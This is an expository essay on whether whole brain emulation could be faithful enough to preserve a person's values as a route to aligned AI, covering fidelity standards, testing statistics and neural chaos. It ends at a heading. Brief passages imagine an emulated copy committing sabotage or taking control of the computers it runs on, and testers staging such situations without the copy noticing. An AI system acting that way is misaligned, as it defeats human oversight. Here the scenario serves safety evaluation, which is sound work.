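# How faithful a whole brain emulation would have to be to serve as a route to aligned AI

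## What whole brain emulation is and why it was proposed as a route to safe AI

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical way of copying a mind. Engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on a computer, where it would behave essentially like the original brain. This definition comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute that later work still takes as its starting point. Neuroscientists want emulations for research and medicine. Some people who worry about advanced AI want them because a copied person would start with human values, which nobody yet knows how to build reliably into a machine designed from scratch.

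The term "emulation" comes from computer science. An emulation reproduces the internal causes of a system's outward results, down to some chosen level of detail, while a simulation only has to reproduce the results, by whatever means work. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the diarist's style and opinions well, but a diary contains far too little information to determine what its writer's brain was like. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

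### Neurons, synapses and the sizes of brains

A neuron is a cell that specialises in electrical signalling. It keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. When its inputs push that voltage past a threshold, it fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second that runs down a long fibre, the axon, towards other cells. The axon meets each of these cells at a synapse, a junction with a gap some 20 to 30 nanometres wide. When a spike arrives, the axon's side of the synapse can release a chemical transmitter. Receptor proteins on the other side bind the transmitter and let electric charge flow into or out of the receiving neuron.

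An excitatory synapse moves the receiving neuron towards its threshold for firing, and an inhibitory synapse holds it back. A single neuron in the human brain may have thousands of synapses, and whether it fires depends on how their effects add up at each moment. Synapses also differ in strength. Experience strengthens some and weakens others, and neuroscientists believe these changes store much of what an animal remembers.

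Real nervous systems are more complicated than this sketch. Most neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans* probably signal with smoothly varying voltages rather than spikes. Some neurons exchange current directly through channels called gap junctions. Neuromodulators such as dopamine, and a large family of small proteins called neuropeptides, change how whole populations of neurons behave, sometimes for hours. Brain cells called glia, which are not neurons, also affect how synapses work.

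A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which, and by how many synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues give the following sizes, and how much had been mapped as of September 2025.

| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Brain volume | Mapped synapse by synapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | about 5,000 chemical synapses | whole body is a few thousandths of a mm³ | whole nervous system |
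| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | over 50 million | about 0.04 mm³ | whole brain |
| Mouse | 63–70 million | 523 million in a single mm³ of cortex | 420–460 mm³ | about 1 mm³ |
| Human | 86 billion | 100–1,000 trillion | about 1,200,000 mm³ | about 1 mm³ |

A human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain and about 600,000 times as many as a fly brain. The mapped piece of human cortex, removed during epilepsy surgery, is less than a millionth of the brain. People had fully checked the tracing of 104 of the piece's roughly 16,000 neurons.

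### The two jobs

Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that copying a brain requires a database of its low-level structure and knowledge of the rules by which its parts interact, but little understanding of how the whole brain produces thought. Their hypothesis makes emulation look like an engineering problem, because intelligence, memories and character would emerge when the model ran, as they do in the original brain, without anyone having to explain them.

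The first step is to record the brain's structure, which destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Newer methods swell the tissue in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses. These methods also let researchers tag particular proteins with coloured labels.

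The labels matter because a wiring map alone reveals little about how strongly one neuron drives another. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of what neuroscience might contribute to AI safety, notes that a synapse's size predicts its strength only loosely, and that researchers have not yet worked out the relation for the vast majority of brain cell types. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue among emulation researchers, includes an argument that the scan must also capture the proteins in neurons' membranes. Human reactions are fast, so single neurons must respond faster still. In that time chemicals can diffuse across the synaptic gap but hardly further, so everything else in fast thought must be electrical. Voltage differences exist only across membranes, so the fast computation must happen in membranes and synapses. Proteins embedded in the membrane, of at least dozens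 of kinds, carry out much of this computation, and a scan that recovered only shapes and connections would miss how much of each kind is present at each location.

The second job is to find the rules, which in practice are equations for each type of neuron and synapse, with adjustable numbers for things like how quickly a cell recovers after firing. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that even a single model neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of these numbers, and a detailed one has millions. Their values have to come largely from recordings of living tissue, which are scarce. The best recordings of the worm capture about half of its 300 neurons for a few minutes.

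The rules fall into two groups by speed. Forward dynamics describe how neurons respond to their inputs from moment to moment while the strengths of their connections stay fixed. Update rules, in the narrow sense, describe how synapses and neurons change with experience over minutes to years. Sandberg and Bostrom use "local update rules" loosely, for whatever carries the brain from one state to the next. The distinction matters a great deal for a copied person, because a model with correct forward dynamics and no update rules might hold a conversation but would keep no lasting memory of it.

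A finished emulation would also need a simulated or robotic body, and surroundings to sense and act on. Schons lists four minimum requirements: a wiring diagram, the relevant non-neuronal cells and hormone-like systems, accurate activity, and lasting change in the wiring. Schons finds no existing model of any animal that meets all four.

### How a neuroscience project became a safety proposal

The 2008 report, which grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, lists several reasons for interest in emulation, including its value to neuroscience, the economic effects of copyable brains, the prospect of personal back-up copies and the possibility of clarifying philosophical questions about mind and identity. AI safety was not among the original motives. The report discusses AI mainly as a contrasting field, with no clear measure of how far off success is, and as a technology that might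 overtake emulation.

The safety argument took shape soon afterwards, among people who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and feared that it would pursue goals hostile to human life. Anna Salamon's conference abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* mentions an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority of participants thought emulation would be a safer route to AGI. Salamon and Carl Shulman, both then at the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a joint talk on the subject at the AGI-11 conference in 2011, according to MIRI (2014).

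In her talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon called emulations "a relatively known quantity compared to AIs". She said they would have our values, and added, over a picture of marching soldiers, that this had its downsides. She expected a world with emulations to change quickly, because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers running on fast hardware can design it sooner. But she claimed that such a world would be a better place to start from. Suppose one side in an arms race is four years ahead, as she said the United States was with the atomic bomb. If it reaches emulation first and can run its emulated researchers a thousand times faster than life, it gains four thousand years of working time in which to design safeguards. Emulated workers could also be tested and reset repeatedly before being given responsibility. She was least sure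 whether anyone could make emulation arrive before AGI.

The idea has come back several times since. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Bostrom argued in 2014 that emulation is the safer path because people and emulations could understand each other, emulations would inherit human motives, and the huge investment in scanning equipment would give the world warning. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports that Eth proposed emulating particularly moral people in 2017. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* took up the subject again because AI was advancing quickly. Its *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* asked whether a deliberate push could bring emulation forward, so that trustworthy software minds would already exist when unaligned AI (AI whose aims don't fit human values) arrived. At the 2023 workshop, the researcher known as davidad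 presented a plan to upload people. The plan appealed to the organiser of a dialogue about it because alignment researchers would not need to become more productive if they could be run faster.

Even people who work on emulation vary in their enthusiasm for it. Schons took up the subject out of worry about AI and is now less certain that emulation would help, given how fast AI is advancing. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* reports that participants at one workshop rated emulation as potentially the neuroscience approach with the greatest impact on AI safety, but also as the least technically feasible.

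### The argument in five premises

The proposals differ in detail, but a strategy of emulation first depends on five claims.

The first premise is that a faithful enough copy of a person keeps that person's values and judgement. Unlike other routes to powerful AI, emulation would not require anyone to write human values down or train a machine to approximate them, because the values would be copied along with everything else in the brain. How faithful the copy must be depends on whether it has to reproduce the exact sequence of neural spikes, their statistics, or the person's dispositions.

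The second premise is that this degree of fidelity is attainable. Scans must capture the brain structure that matters, neuroscientists must find the rules that govern how it works, and the resulting model must run on a computer that can be built. Sandberg and Bostrom add a condition they call scale separation, which requires that there be a level of detail, somewhere between atoms and whole brain regions, below which the model can safely ignore what happens.

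The third premise is that we could tell when an emulation was faithful enough. A copy might talk like the original for an afternoon and still differ in ways that show only after months or in a crisis. People would need a test that could detect such differences before they relied on the copy.

The fourth premise is that the copy would stay trustworthy in its new circumstances. An emulated person could think much faster than any human, exist in thousands of instances, and be restarted repeatedly from the same saved state. Other people could edit it, and it could also edit itself. All our evidence about how well or badly people behave comes from people to whom none of this applied.

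The fifth premise is that emulation would arrive in time and that the research would not produce unsafe AI first. Salamon named hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience as the main inputs to emulation, and observed that all three also speed up AI modelled on the brain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* builds on that worry. It accepts that a finished emulation would be "aligned or mostly-aligned", but warns about the partial emulations that would come before it.

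*NeuroAI for AI Safety* points out that emulations need only be safer than the AI that would otherwise be built, so the fourth premise does not require them to be perfectly virtuous. But the strategy depends on all the premises being true. Even a perfect copy would not support it if the copy arrived too late or nobody could verify it.

### Why chaos, criticality and noise bear on the second premise

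Some doubts about the second premise are practical ones about funding and microscopy, while others are about whether an approximate model can capture a brain's behaviour even in principle. Sandberg and Bostrom contrast a laser, whose overall behaviour physicists can predict without tracking its individual atoms, with a turbulent fluid, whose large-scale behaviour they can predict only by simulating the small scales too. They wrote that emulation would be infeasible if brains resembled the fluid. They cite an experiment that gives some reason for concern, in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it had sensed.

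The most familiar form of the worry is that the brain may be chaotic. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow exponentially until two runs that began almost alike no longer resemble each other in detail. Every scan contains small errors, so a chaotic emulation would drift away from its original however good the scan. Networks of as few as three neurons can behave chaotically, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought it very plausible that the brain does too.

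A network of neurons is critical when each spike causes, on average, one further spike. If the average is lower, a burst of activity dies out, and if it is higher, the burst can keep growing. Some neuroscientists think the cortex is close to critical, in which case a single extra spike in the emulation could set off a long cascade that never occurred in the original brain.

Noise is another difficulty, because it prevents an emulation from matching the original brain spike for spike. Whether a synapse releases transmitter when a spike arrives depends partly on chance, so a brain that could live through the same minute twice would not produce the same spikes both times. Sandberg and Bostrom were still hopeful, since people evidently think and remember despite the noise. They suggested a looser standard, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise and the copy is "practically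 indistinguishable from a possible evolution of the original system".

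## What it means for an emulation to be faithful, and how that is measured

People can mean different things when they ask whether an emulation would be faithful. Suppose an official once turned down a bribe, and engineers later emulate her brain and put the copy in the same position. Faithfulness might require the copy to repeat her refusal exactly, down to every neural spike and the length of the pause before she spoke. It might require only that the copy refuse bribes about as often as she did. Or it might require the copy to refuse whenever she would have, including when offered a kind of bribe she never encountered.

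An emulation has trajectory fidelity if it exactly repeats the original brain's activity, producing the same spikes at the same times. In Sandberg and Bostrom's strict mathematical version of this standard, the brain's state at time t, x(t), and the model's state, X(t), start almost alike and receive the same inputs, and the gap |x(t) − X(t)| must stay below a fixed tolerance from then on. A chaotic system fails this test unless the starting states match perfectly.

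Statistical fidelity means that the copy's activity and behaviour have the same probabilities as the original's, though not the same sequence. Climate and weather differ in a similar way. Climatologists know roughly how often it rains in Oxford in March, but nobody can forecast whether it will rain there on a particular day next March. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, uses this comparison to propose "climate fidelity" as the right standard for copies of people over long periods. Researchers who fit models to chaotic systems already use a similar standard. *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2023) scores its models on short-term prediction and on whether they visit the same states as the real system in the same proportions and have the same rhythms.

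Dispositional fidelity means that the copy keeps the original's values, judgement and habits across situations, including new ones. It allows more variation in detail than statistical fidelity does, since neurons could fire at somewhat different rates as long as the person made the same kinds of choice. But it covers a wider range of situations, because statistics from ordinary life may leave out the ones that matter most. Brunet narrows the gap between the two by defining a person's climate as P(response | history, context), the probability of each response given what the person has lived through and their current situation. Two managers who lose their temper equally often have different dispositions if one does so with subordinates and the other with superiors.

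### What the 2008 roadmap and the 2025 report require

Sandberg and Bostrom rate emulations on two scales, one for what the emulation achieves and one for how much biological detail it contains. The achievement scale is as follows.

| Level | What the project must achieve |
|---|---|
| 1a, 1b, 2 | An inventory of the brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database that combines them (not yet an emulation) |
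| 3 | A substantial range of the basic activity of a brain, such as slow-wave sleep or waking |
| 4 | The full range of behaviour and learning capacity typical of the species |
| 5 | Activity more like that of the original brain than that of any other brain, with most memories and skills kept |
| 6a | The ability to fill a social role; in the limiting case, people who know the person cannot tell the copy's responses from the original's |
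| 6b | Consciousness of the same kind as the original's |
| 6c | Being a continuation of the original person |

No level requires trajectory fidelity. Level 5 requires only a resemblance to one individual. A man in the early stages of dementia would probably meet that standard, because his brain still resembles his own earlier brain more than it resembles anyone else's. Level 6a comes closest to dispositional fidelity, but Sandberg and Bostrom describe the level 6 criteria as poorly understood and hard to turn into measurements, and they concentrate on levels 1 to 5. They did not design their plan to guarantee that an emulation would keep a person's moral scruples.

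The scale of detail has eleven levels, from abstract modules of information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants expected emulation to need something between level 4, a network of spiking neurons, and level 6, which adds the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. An emulation's place on one scale does not determine its place on the other, because a very detailed model with a wrong constant could fail to behave like any particular person.

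The more recent definition leans towards biological detail. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), requires a "minimal brain emulation" to include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, distinguish types of cell, run at the timescale of spikes, and use at least point neurons, which model the whole cell as one electrical unit without branches. The definition does not require learning, so a model with fixed connection strengths could count as a minimal emulation and still fail level 4 of the 2008 scale, which requires the full human capacity to learn.

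Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, sets a higher bar for what he calls a biologically faithful emulation. It must reproduce the growth and pruning of connections, model neurons in several compartments, include interacting chemical signalling systems and have a virtual body. These criteria still cover only what a model must contain. Zanichelli and colleagues say that meeting their own minimum only makes a model a candidate, and that faithfulness is a separate, quantitative matter of how well its predictions match the living reference. Their report has another scale for a model's outputs, and its most demanding level is a fair description of dispositional fidelity. That level includes a complete personality profile, learning over years and correct behaviour in situations unlike those used to build the model.

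### Scale separation

Every practical plan for emulation leaves something out, and relies on the assumption of scale separation, which is that everything below some level of detail can be replaced with something simpler. Carboncopies Foundation's *Updating the Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation Part 5* (2020), a workshop announcement, compares this to playing an old Nintendo game on a PC. The emulator has to reproduce the console's operations on bits and its inputs and outputs, but it can ignore the original circuits and the quality of their silicon.

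The console's designers built that boundary in on purpose, but evolution had no reason to do the same for the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom still suggest several places where one might exist. An emulation might be able to replace the chemistry inside a synapse with a simple rule for how that chemistry affects signals and the synapse's strength. At a smaller scale, it might be able to replace the movements of individual molecules with average concentrations. They think it less likely that an emulation could treat a whole column of cortical neurons as one unit.

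Whether there is a boundary below which details stop mattering depends partly on the kind of fidelity. In one experiment, stimulating a single neuron swayed an animal's decision about what it had sensed. This is evidence against such a boundary for trajectory fidelity, since one wrong spike can change what the animal does next. But a very small influence can tip an animal that is almost undecided, and the result does not show that one neuron changes how the animal decides across thousands of cases. The boundary could be at a much higher level for a person's character than for the exact sequence of their thoughts.

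### The duplicate in an identical room

Even a perfect copy of a brain would fail a test of trajectory fidelity, which suggests that the test is too strict. Suppose a machine built a living duplicate of a person, with every atom in the right place, and put the duplicate in a room identical to the original's. No emulation could start from a better copy. Yet the two brains would soon differ, because chance partly determines whether each synapse releases its transmitter. Some of these small differences would grow, and after a while the two people might be thinking about different things.

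Nobody would conclude that an exact duplicate of a brain had the wrong values. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that a material copy of the brain would meet all their criteria, except possibly personal identity. A standard is no use for judging imperfect copies if even a perfect copy would fail it. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) reaches a similar view from the philosophy of mind, that demanding exact sameness would exclude every realistic case, including biological ones, because no two physical systems agree in every microscopic detail.

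The duplicate's drift is harmless because it comes from the same kinds of chance event that affect the original. A badly made emulation would also drift, and an observer who saw only that the copy and the original had diverged could not tell which kind of drift it was. It is more useful to compare the copy with the range of things the original might have done. Brunet writes that the best clone "diverges from the original as the original would have diverged from itself". Brunet acknowledges that nobody can observe that range directly, because a person lives only once. Researchers have to estimate it from the few occasions when somebody faces nearly the same situation twice, and fill in the rest with a model.

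### Drink, sleep loss and dementia

The duplicate has the same character as the original despite differing from it in countless details. A person's judgement can also change while they stay the same in most other respects.

After several drinks, people still know their names, speak their language and recognise their friends. Their brains' wiring hasn't changed since that morning. But some will drive home, which they would have refused to do sober. Alcohol acts on receptor proteins throughout the brain, strengthening the effect of some inhibitory synapses and weakening that of some excitatory ones. Similarly, a night without sleep can make a surgeon more careless and short-tempered while leaving their knowledge intact.

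Frontotemporal dementia is a more lasting example. It destroys tissue at the front and sides of the brain, and in its most common form people may become callous or impulsive early on, while they can still remember recent events and find their way around. Brunet cites a study of 248 caregivers of people with neurodegenerative diseases, in which loss of moral character contributed more than loss of memory to caregivers' sense that the patient was no longer the same person. The study measured how caregivers saw the patients and did not test the patients' own choices, so it is evidence more about what people mean by "the same person" than about how brains fail.

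A modelling error in an emulation could have a similar effect. Errors scattered at random over trillions of synapses might largely cancel out. But if the modellers set the strength of one type of inhibitory synapse 10% too high, the error would push in the same direction everywhere, as a drug does, and it would not wear off. The cases don't show that such an error is likely, or that 10% would be enough to change somebody's values. They do show that a brain can lose judgement without losing much else, so a copy's fluency and good memory are weak evidence that its values match the original's.

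They don't refute scale separation either. Alcohol molecules are far smaller than a synapse, but a model could represent their main effects by changing synaptic strengths, without tracking each molecule, as long as those strengths are right on average.

### Behaviour that appears only under pressure

Tests of statistical fidelity can miss such errors because researchers can only collect statistics in the situations they observe. If the copy's activity and behaviour had the right probabilities in every possible situation, its dispositions would match the original's too.

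*Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics* (García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simple system that behaves like a marble jolted at random in a landscape with two valleys. An outside push of size u tilts the landscape, and its effect on the marble is b × u, where b is the system's sensitivity to pushes. Without a push, u is zero and b has no effect, so two systems with very different sensitivities will move in statistically identical ways, however long anyone watches them. If both are then pushed equally hard, one marble may cross into the other valley while the second stays where it is.

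They then trained two identical neural networks on 60 such systems, one on undisturbed runs and the other on runs with pushes. Both had to adapt to 20 new systems. In the example they follow most closely, the network trained on undisturbed runs predicted almost the same forces on the marble with a strong push as without one. It correctly predicted that the marble would end up in the other valley, but it predicted a later crossing than actually occurred and had not learned what the push does. Anyone who checked only the final outcome would have passed it. The network trained with pushes got the timing nearly right, though it underestimated how much the outcome varied from run to run.

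These systems have a single variable, and the networks learned from exact values with no measurement error, so the experiment does not show how well anyone could model a brain's responses. Living brains also receive input all the time, and ordinary life tests many of their sensitivities, but not how someone responds to a temptation or a kind of power they have never had. Systems with several stable regimes are harder to model because, as *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024) points out, each regime has its own long-run statistics, so a model that is right about one may be wrong about another.

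Premise 1, the claim that a faithful enough copy keeps the person's values and judgement, therefore needs dispositional fidelity. Trajectory fidelity is too strict a standard, because even a perfect duplicate could not meet it. Statistical fidelity in familiar situations is useful evidence, but a copy could have it and still behave badly in a crisis. Some errors also matter more than others. A copy that has forgotten a cousin's birthday or lost some piano skill may be as safe as the original, whereas a small loss of honesty could matter a great deal. A reasonable limit on errors in values and judgement is how much the original's own values and judgement vary from one sober, well-rested day to another.

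### Scoring a copy against its original

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose two sets of tests. The first compares the emulated network's activity with the brain's, including firing rates, the intervals between spikes and how closely neurons fire in step. The second is a battery of psychological tests covering memory, planning, language, social understanding and personal recollections. The emulation should match the original's scores rather than beat them, so a copy of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia. They regard even a comprehensive battery as necessary but not sufficient, and they note that there is no agreement on which tests to use or what score is good enough.

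Faithfulness is hard to measure partly because people are inconsistent. Suppose someone answers a long questionnaire, takes it again two weeks later, and gives the same answer 80% of the time. If a copy matches the first set of answers 68% of the time, it is fairer to compare that with 80% than with 100%, which gives a score of 68/80 = 0.85. The 80% is the noise ceiling, the rate at which the original agrees with itself on repeated trials, and so the most agreement anyone can ask of a copy.

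A copy can score above 1 by being more predictable than the person, which does not make it more faithful. If a person answers "yes" to a question nine times in ten, at random, two of their answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A copy that always says "yes" will match them 90% of the time and score 0.90/0.82, or about 1.10. A faithful copy would vary its answers as the person does and score 1.

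*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) applied this kind of score to real people. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model, told it to imitate that person, and compared its answers with the person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Brunet reports that in the 2024 version, the simulations matched participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Simulations given only demographic facts, such as age and race, scored about 70%.

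A later revision of the same study used a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and added survey answers to the interviews. Its results illustrate the scale better. The right-hand column shows each accuracy divided by the participants' 79.5%.

| Source of the answers | Matches the person's answer | Share of noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.44 |
| The most common answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 |
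| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| Smaller model, also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% | 0.95 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

A score of 0.92 overstates how well the model captures individuals, because giving everybody the most common answer already scores 0.75. Measured from that baseline, the model given both interview and survey covered about two thirds of the distance to the ceiling. The score is also rather insensitive to how much information the model has about each person. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

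None of these models contains any information about the participants' brains, so they are simulations in the strict sense. Since they still do well on questionnaires, a high score cannot show that a copy works like the original inside. The same problem arises with models of animals, where a model can reproduce an animal's behaviour even if it gets the brain wrong.

The simulations did much worse when acting on values could cost people money. Participants also played five economic games for real stakes, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21 on average. The simulations with interviews and surveys were off by 0.29, no better than predicting the average choice for everyone, which was off by 0.28. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal how people see themselves and what they say they value,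 but not how this turns into behaviour when money or reputation is at stake. The simulations also exaggerated how much people respond to changes in circumstances, overstating the effects of interventions in five published psychology experiments by a median factor of 4.9.

An emulation might well do better on such tests, since it would copy the machinery that makes the choices and not just the person's account of them. But matching someone's survey answers doesn't guarantee matching their choices when something is at stake. A project could report 0.95 on a large battery of questions and still know little about what its copy would do with real power. Fidelity over longer periods may also be untested, since Brunet knows of no published study in which judges dealt with a copy of someone for weeks or months to see when they noticed a difference.

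Asking the copy whether it is still the same person is also not much use. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for possible revival, one respondent remarked that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast for emulation would by definition go on expressing enthusiasm. An unfaithful one might do so too, because someone with impaired judgment can be confident that nothing is wrong.

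Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers must record the original person's answers, choices and reactions beforehand. If the copy later does something odd, they can't find out what the original would have done. Linssen and Koene recommend testing the copy immediately after it starts running, because losing a biological body could change someone's personality, desires and goals. This is a sensible way to find copying errors, but a change in values that develops over a year of life as software matters about as much for safety as one caused by a bad scan.

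### How much a clean record proves

The average rate at which a copy's decisions match the original's is a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. A copy could match the original on 99.9% of decisions and still be unacceptable if the remaining decisions included sabotage. Testers would put the copy through many trials and count such failures.

Suppose testers run 3,000 independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 1 in 1,000 and n is 3,000. So the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper bound is close to 3/n. One failure in the 3,000 trials would raise the bound to about 1 in 630.

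An upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate is not very reassuring for a worker that people can copy. If 1,000 copies each made 100 important decisions a day, a rate just under the bound would mean nearly 100 failures a day. To bring the bound down to 1 in a million, the testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

Emulations would be easier to test repeatedly than human job candidates, because testers could restart the copy from a saved state as often as they liked. At a thousand times real-time speed, 3,000 one-hour trials would take three hours on one machine. However, every trial would begin with the same person in the same mood on the same day. The trials could not reveal a fault that develops over months, and they would be independent only for questions about that one starting state. To learn how often the copy fails when it is tired, grieving or a year older,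 testers would have to start from many different states, some of which would take a long simulated life to reach.

The bound also applies only to situations like those in the trials. Testers who watched the copy refuse small bribes three million times in a simulated office would learn little about what it would do if it found it could take control of the computers it runs on. They could stage that situation, as long as the copy didn't realize it was staged, but they would have no record of the original facing it to compare with the result.

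## Whether chaos rules out a faithful copy

Chaos can occur without randomness. A pinball follows fixed rules, but two balls launched almost identically take similar paths for only a bounce or two, and after a few more they are in different parts of the table. If brains are chaotic too, the small errors in any scan will likewise make an emulation drift away from its original.

### How fast errors grow

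The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average rate at which a tiny difference between two runs grows. As long as the difference stays small,

error(t) = error(0) × exp(λt).

The error shrinks toward zero if λ is negative. If λ is positive, the system is chaotic, and the error grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, in every period of length 1/λ.

Suppose that errors in an emulated brain grow e-fold every 10 milliseconds. If a scan captures the brain's state with a relative error of 10⁻³, the error reaches order one after ln(1,000) × 10 ms, or about 69 ms. At that point, the copy's activity no longer resembles the original's in detail. With an impossibly precise scan, whose error is 10⁻¹⁵, this would take ln(10¹⁵) × 10 ms, or about 345 ms, so twelve orders of magnitude more precision would delay the divergence by only about a quarter of a second.

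The rate in this example is made up, but some real neurons come close to it. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), a review of the experimental evidence, cites cells from a guinea pig's brainstem in which errors doubled every 5 to 10 ms (e-fold growth every 7 to 14 ms). Scalp recordings during epileptic seizures gave a doubling time of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Even at that slower rate, an emulation started from the impossibly good scan would diverge from the original within 25 seconds.

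### Where the chaos comes from

Kadmon (2024), in *Efficient coding with chaotic neural networks*, points out that a neuron removed from the brain responds predictably to a steady current, while the same neuron in a network fires irregularly and responds differently each time to the same stimulus. Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers explained in 1988 how this irregularity could arise without any randomness in the neurons.

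Their model gives each neuron a smoothly varying level of activity instead of spikes. The state of neuron i, written xᵢ, changes according to

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ φ(xⱼ).

The first term pulls the neuron back towards rest. The second adds up its inputs from the other neurons, where Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from neuron j and φ is an S-shaped curve that limits how strongly any neuron can respond. The modellers drew the connection strengths at random, with mean zero and variance g²/N for a network of N neurons, so g sets their overall scale. Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2009) explain in *Stimulus-Dependent Suppression of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks* that when a very large network of this kind is left alone, all activity dies away if g is below 1, and the network is chaotic if g is above 1. In the chaotic case, the fixed random wiring is enough to keep the activity irregular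 forever.

Cortical neurons fire irregularly, even though each receives thousands of inputs that ought to average out to a steady current and produce regular firing. Van Vreeswijk and Sompolinsky proposed in 1996 that excitation and inhibition nearly cancel, so that a neuron's voltage stays below its threshold and only an occasional fluctuation makes it fire. They showed that large, sparsely connected networks can settle into this balanced state by themselves. Their model neurons could only be on or off, and flipping a single one made the network diverge faster than exponentially from the course it would otherwise have taken, as Jahnke, Memmesheimer and Timme (2013) recount in *How Chaotic is the Balanced State?*.

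Monteforte and Wolf (2010), in *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State*, got less extreme results with a more realistic neuron model, which includes the upswing of voltage into a spike. Their network showed ordinary chaos, with a finite λ. It lost about one bit of information about its earlier state per spike per neuron, roughly as much as a spike in sensory cortex carries about a stimulus. They concluded that cortex was unlikely to produce long, precisely timed sequences of spikes reliably.

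But irregular firing doesn't prove that a network is chaotic. Jahnke and colleagues studied networks in which neurons only inhibit one another and synapses act quickly. The firing looked just as erratic, but small disturbances shrank, and after a very long time the network settled into a repeating cycle. When they slowed the synapses or added enough excitatory connections, the network became chaotic while its firing stayed highly irregular.

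### Stable until a spike goes missing

Some networks that pass the usual test for stability are still very sensitive to larger disturbances. In *Reservoirs of Stability*, Monteforte and Wolf (2011) studied inhibitory networks of up to 100,000 neurons in which λ was negative, so tiny errors faded. When they deleted a single spike, the neurons it would have inhibited fired a little more, which inhibited others. In total, one extra spike made up for the missing one, and the network's overall firing rate returned to normal almost at once, but the detailed pattern of firing never recovered. For neurons with 1,000 inputs each, firing 10 times a second, the formula they fitted implies that the difference between the runs with and without the deleted spike grew by a factor of e about every tenth of a millisecond.

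They picture the network's state as moving along a tube. A small nudge leaves the state inside the tube, where it returns to its old path, but a larger one pushes it into a neighbouring tube that leads somewhere else. A nudge of size ε moves the state to another tube with probability 1 − exp(−ε/r), where r is the typical tube radius. The tubes narrow as the network grows. A network with 100 times as many neurons, and the same number of inputs to each, has tubes a tenth as wide.

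In principle, then, a sufficiently precise copy of a non-chaotic brain could follow its original indefinitely. But a single synapse failing to release its transmitter is sometimes enough to push these networks into another tube, and real synapses often fail. A copy would therefore have no realistic chance of staying on its original's trajectory, even if brains turned out not to be chaotic in the strict sense.

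How chaotic a network is also depends on details of its neurons that simple models leave out. Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024), in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, varied how abruptly each model neuron's voltage takes off at the start of a spike. As the take-off became more abrupt, λ first rose and then fell. Networks with abrupt spikes had long periods of near stability, interrupted by short bursts of intense chaos when an input arrived while a neuron's voltage was rising into a spike. The same thing happened in a model of a column of cortex with 77,169 neurons and about 285 million synapses. They think real cortical neurons spike this abruptly, so a single average growth rate may be a poor guide to how a brain diverges from moment to moment.

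### Input can suppress chaos

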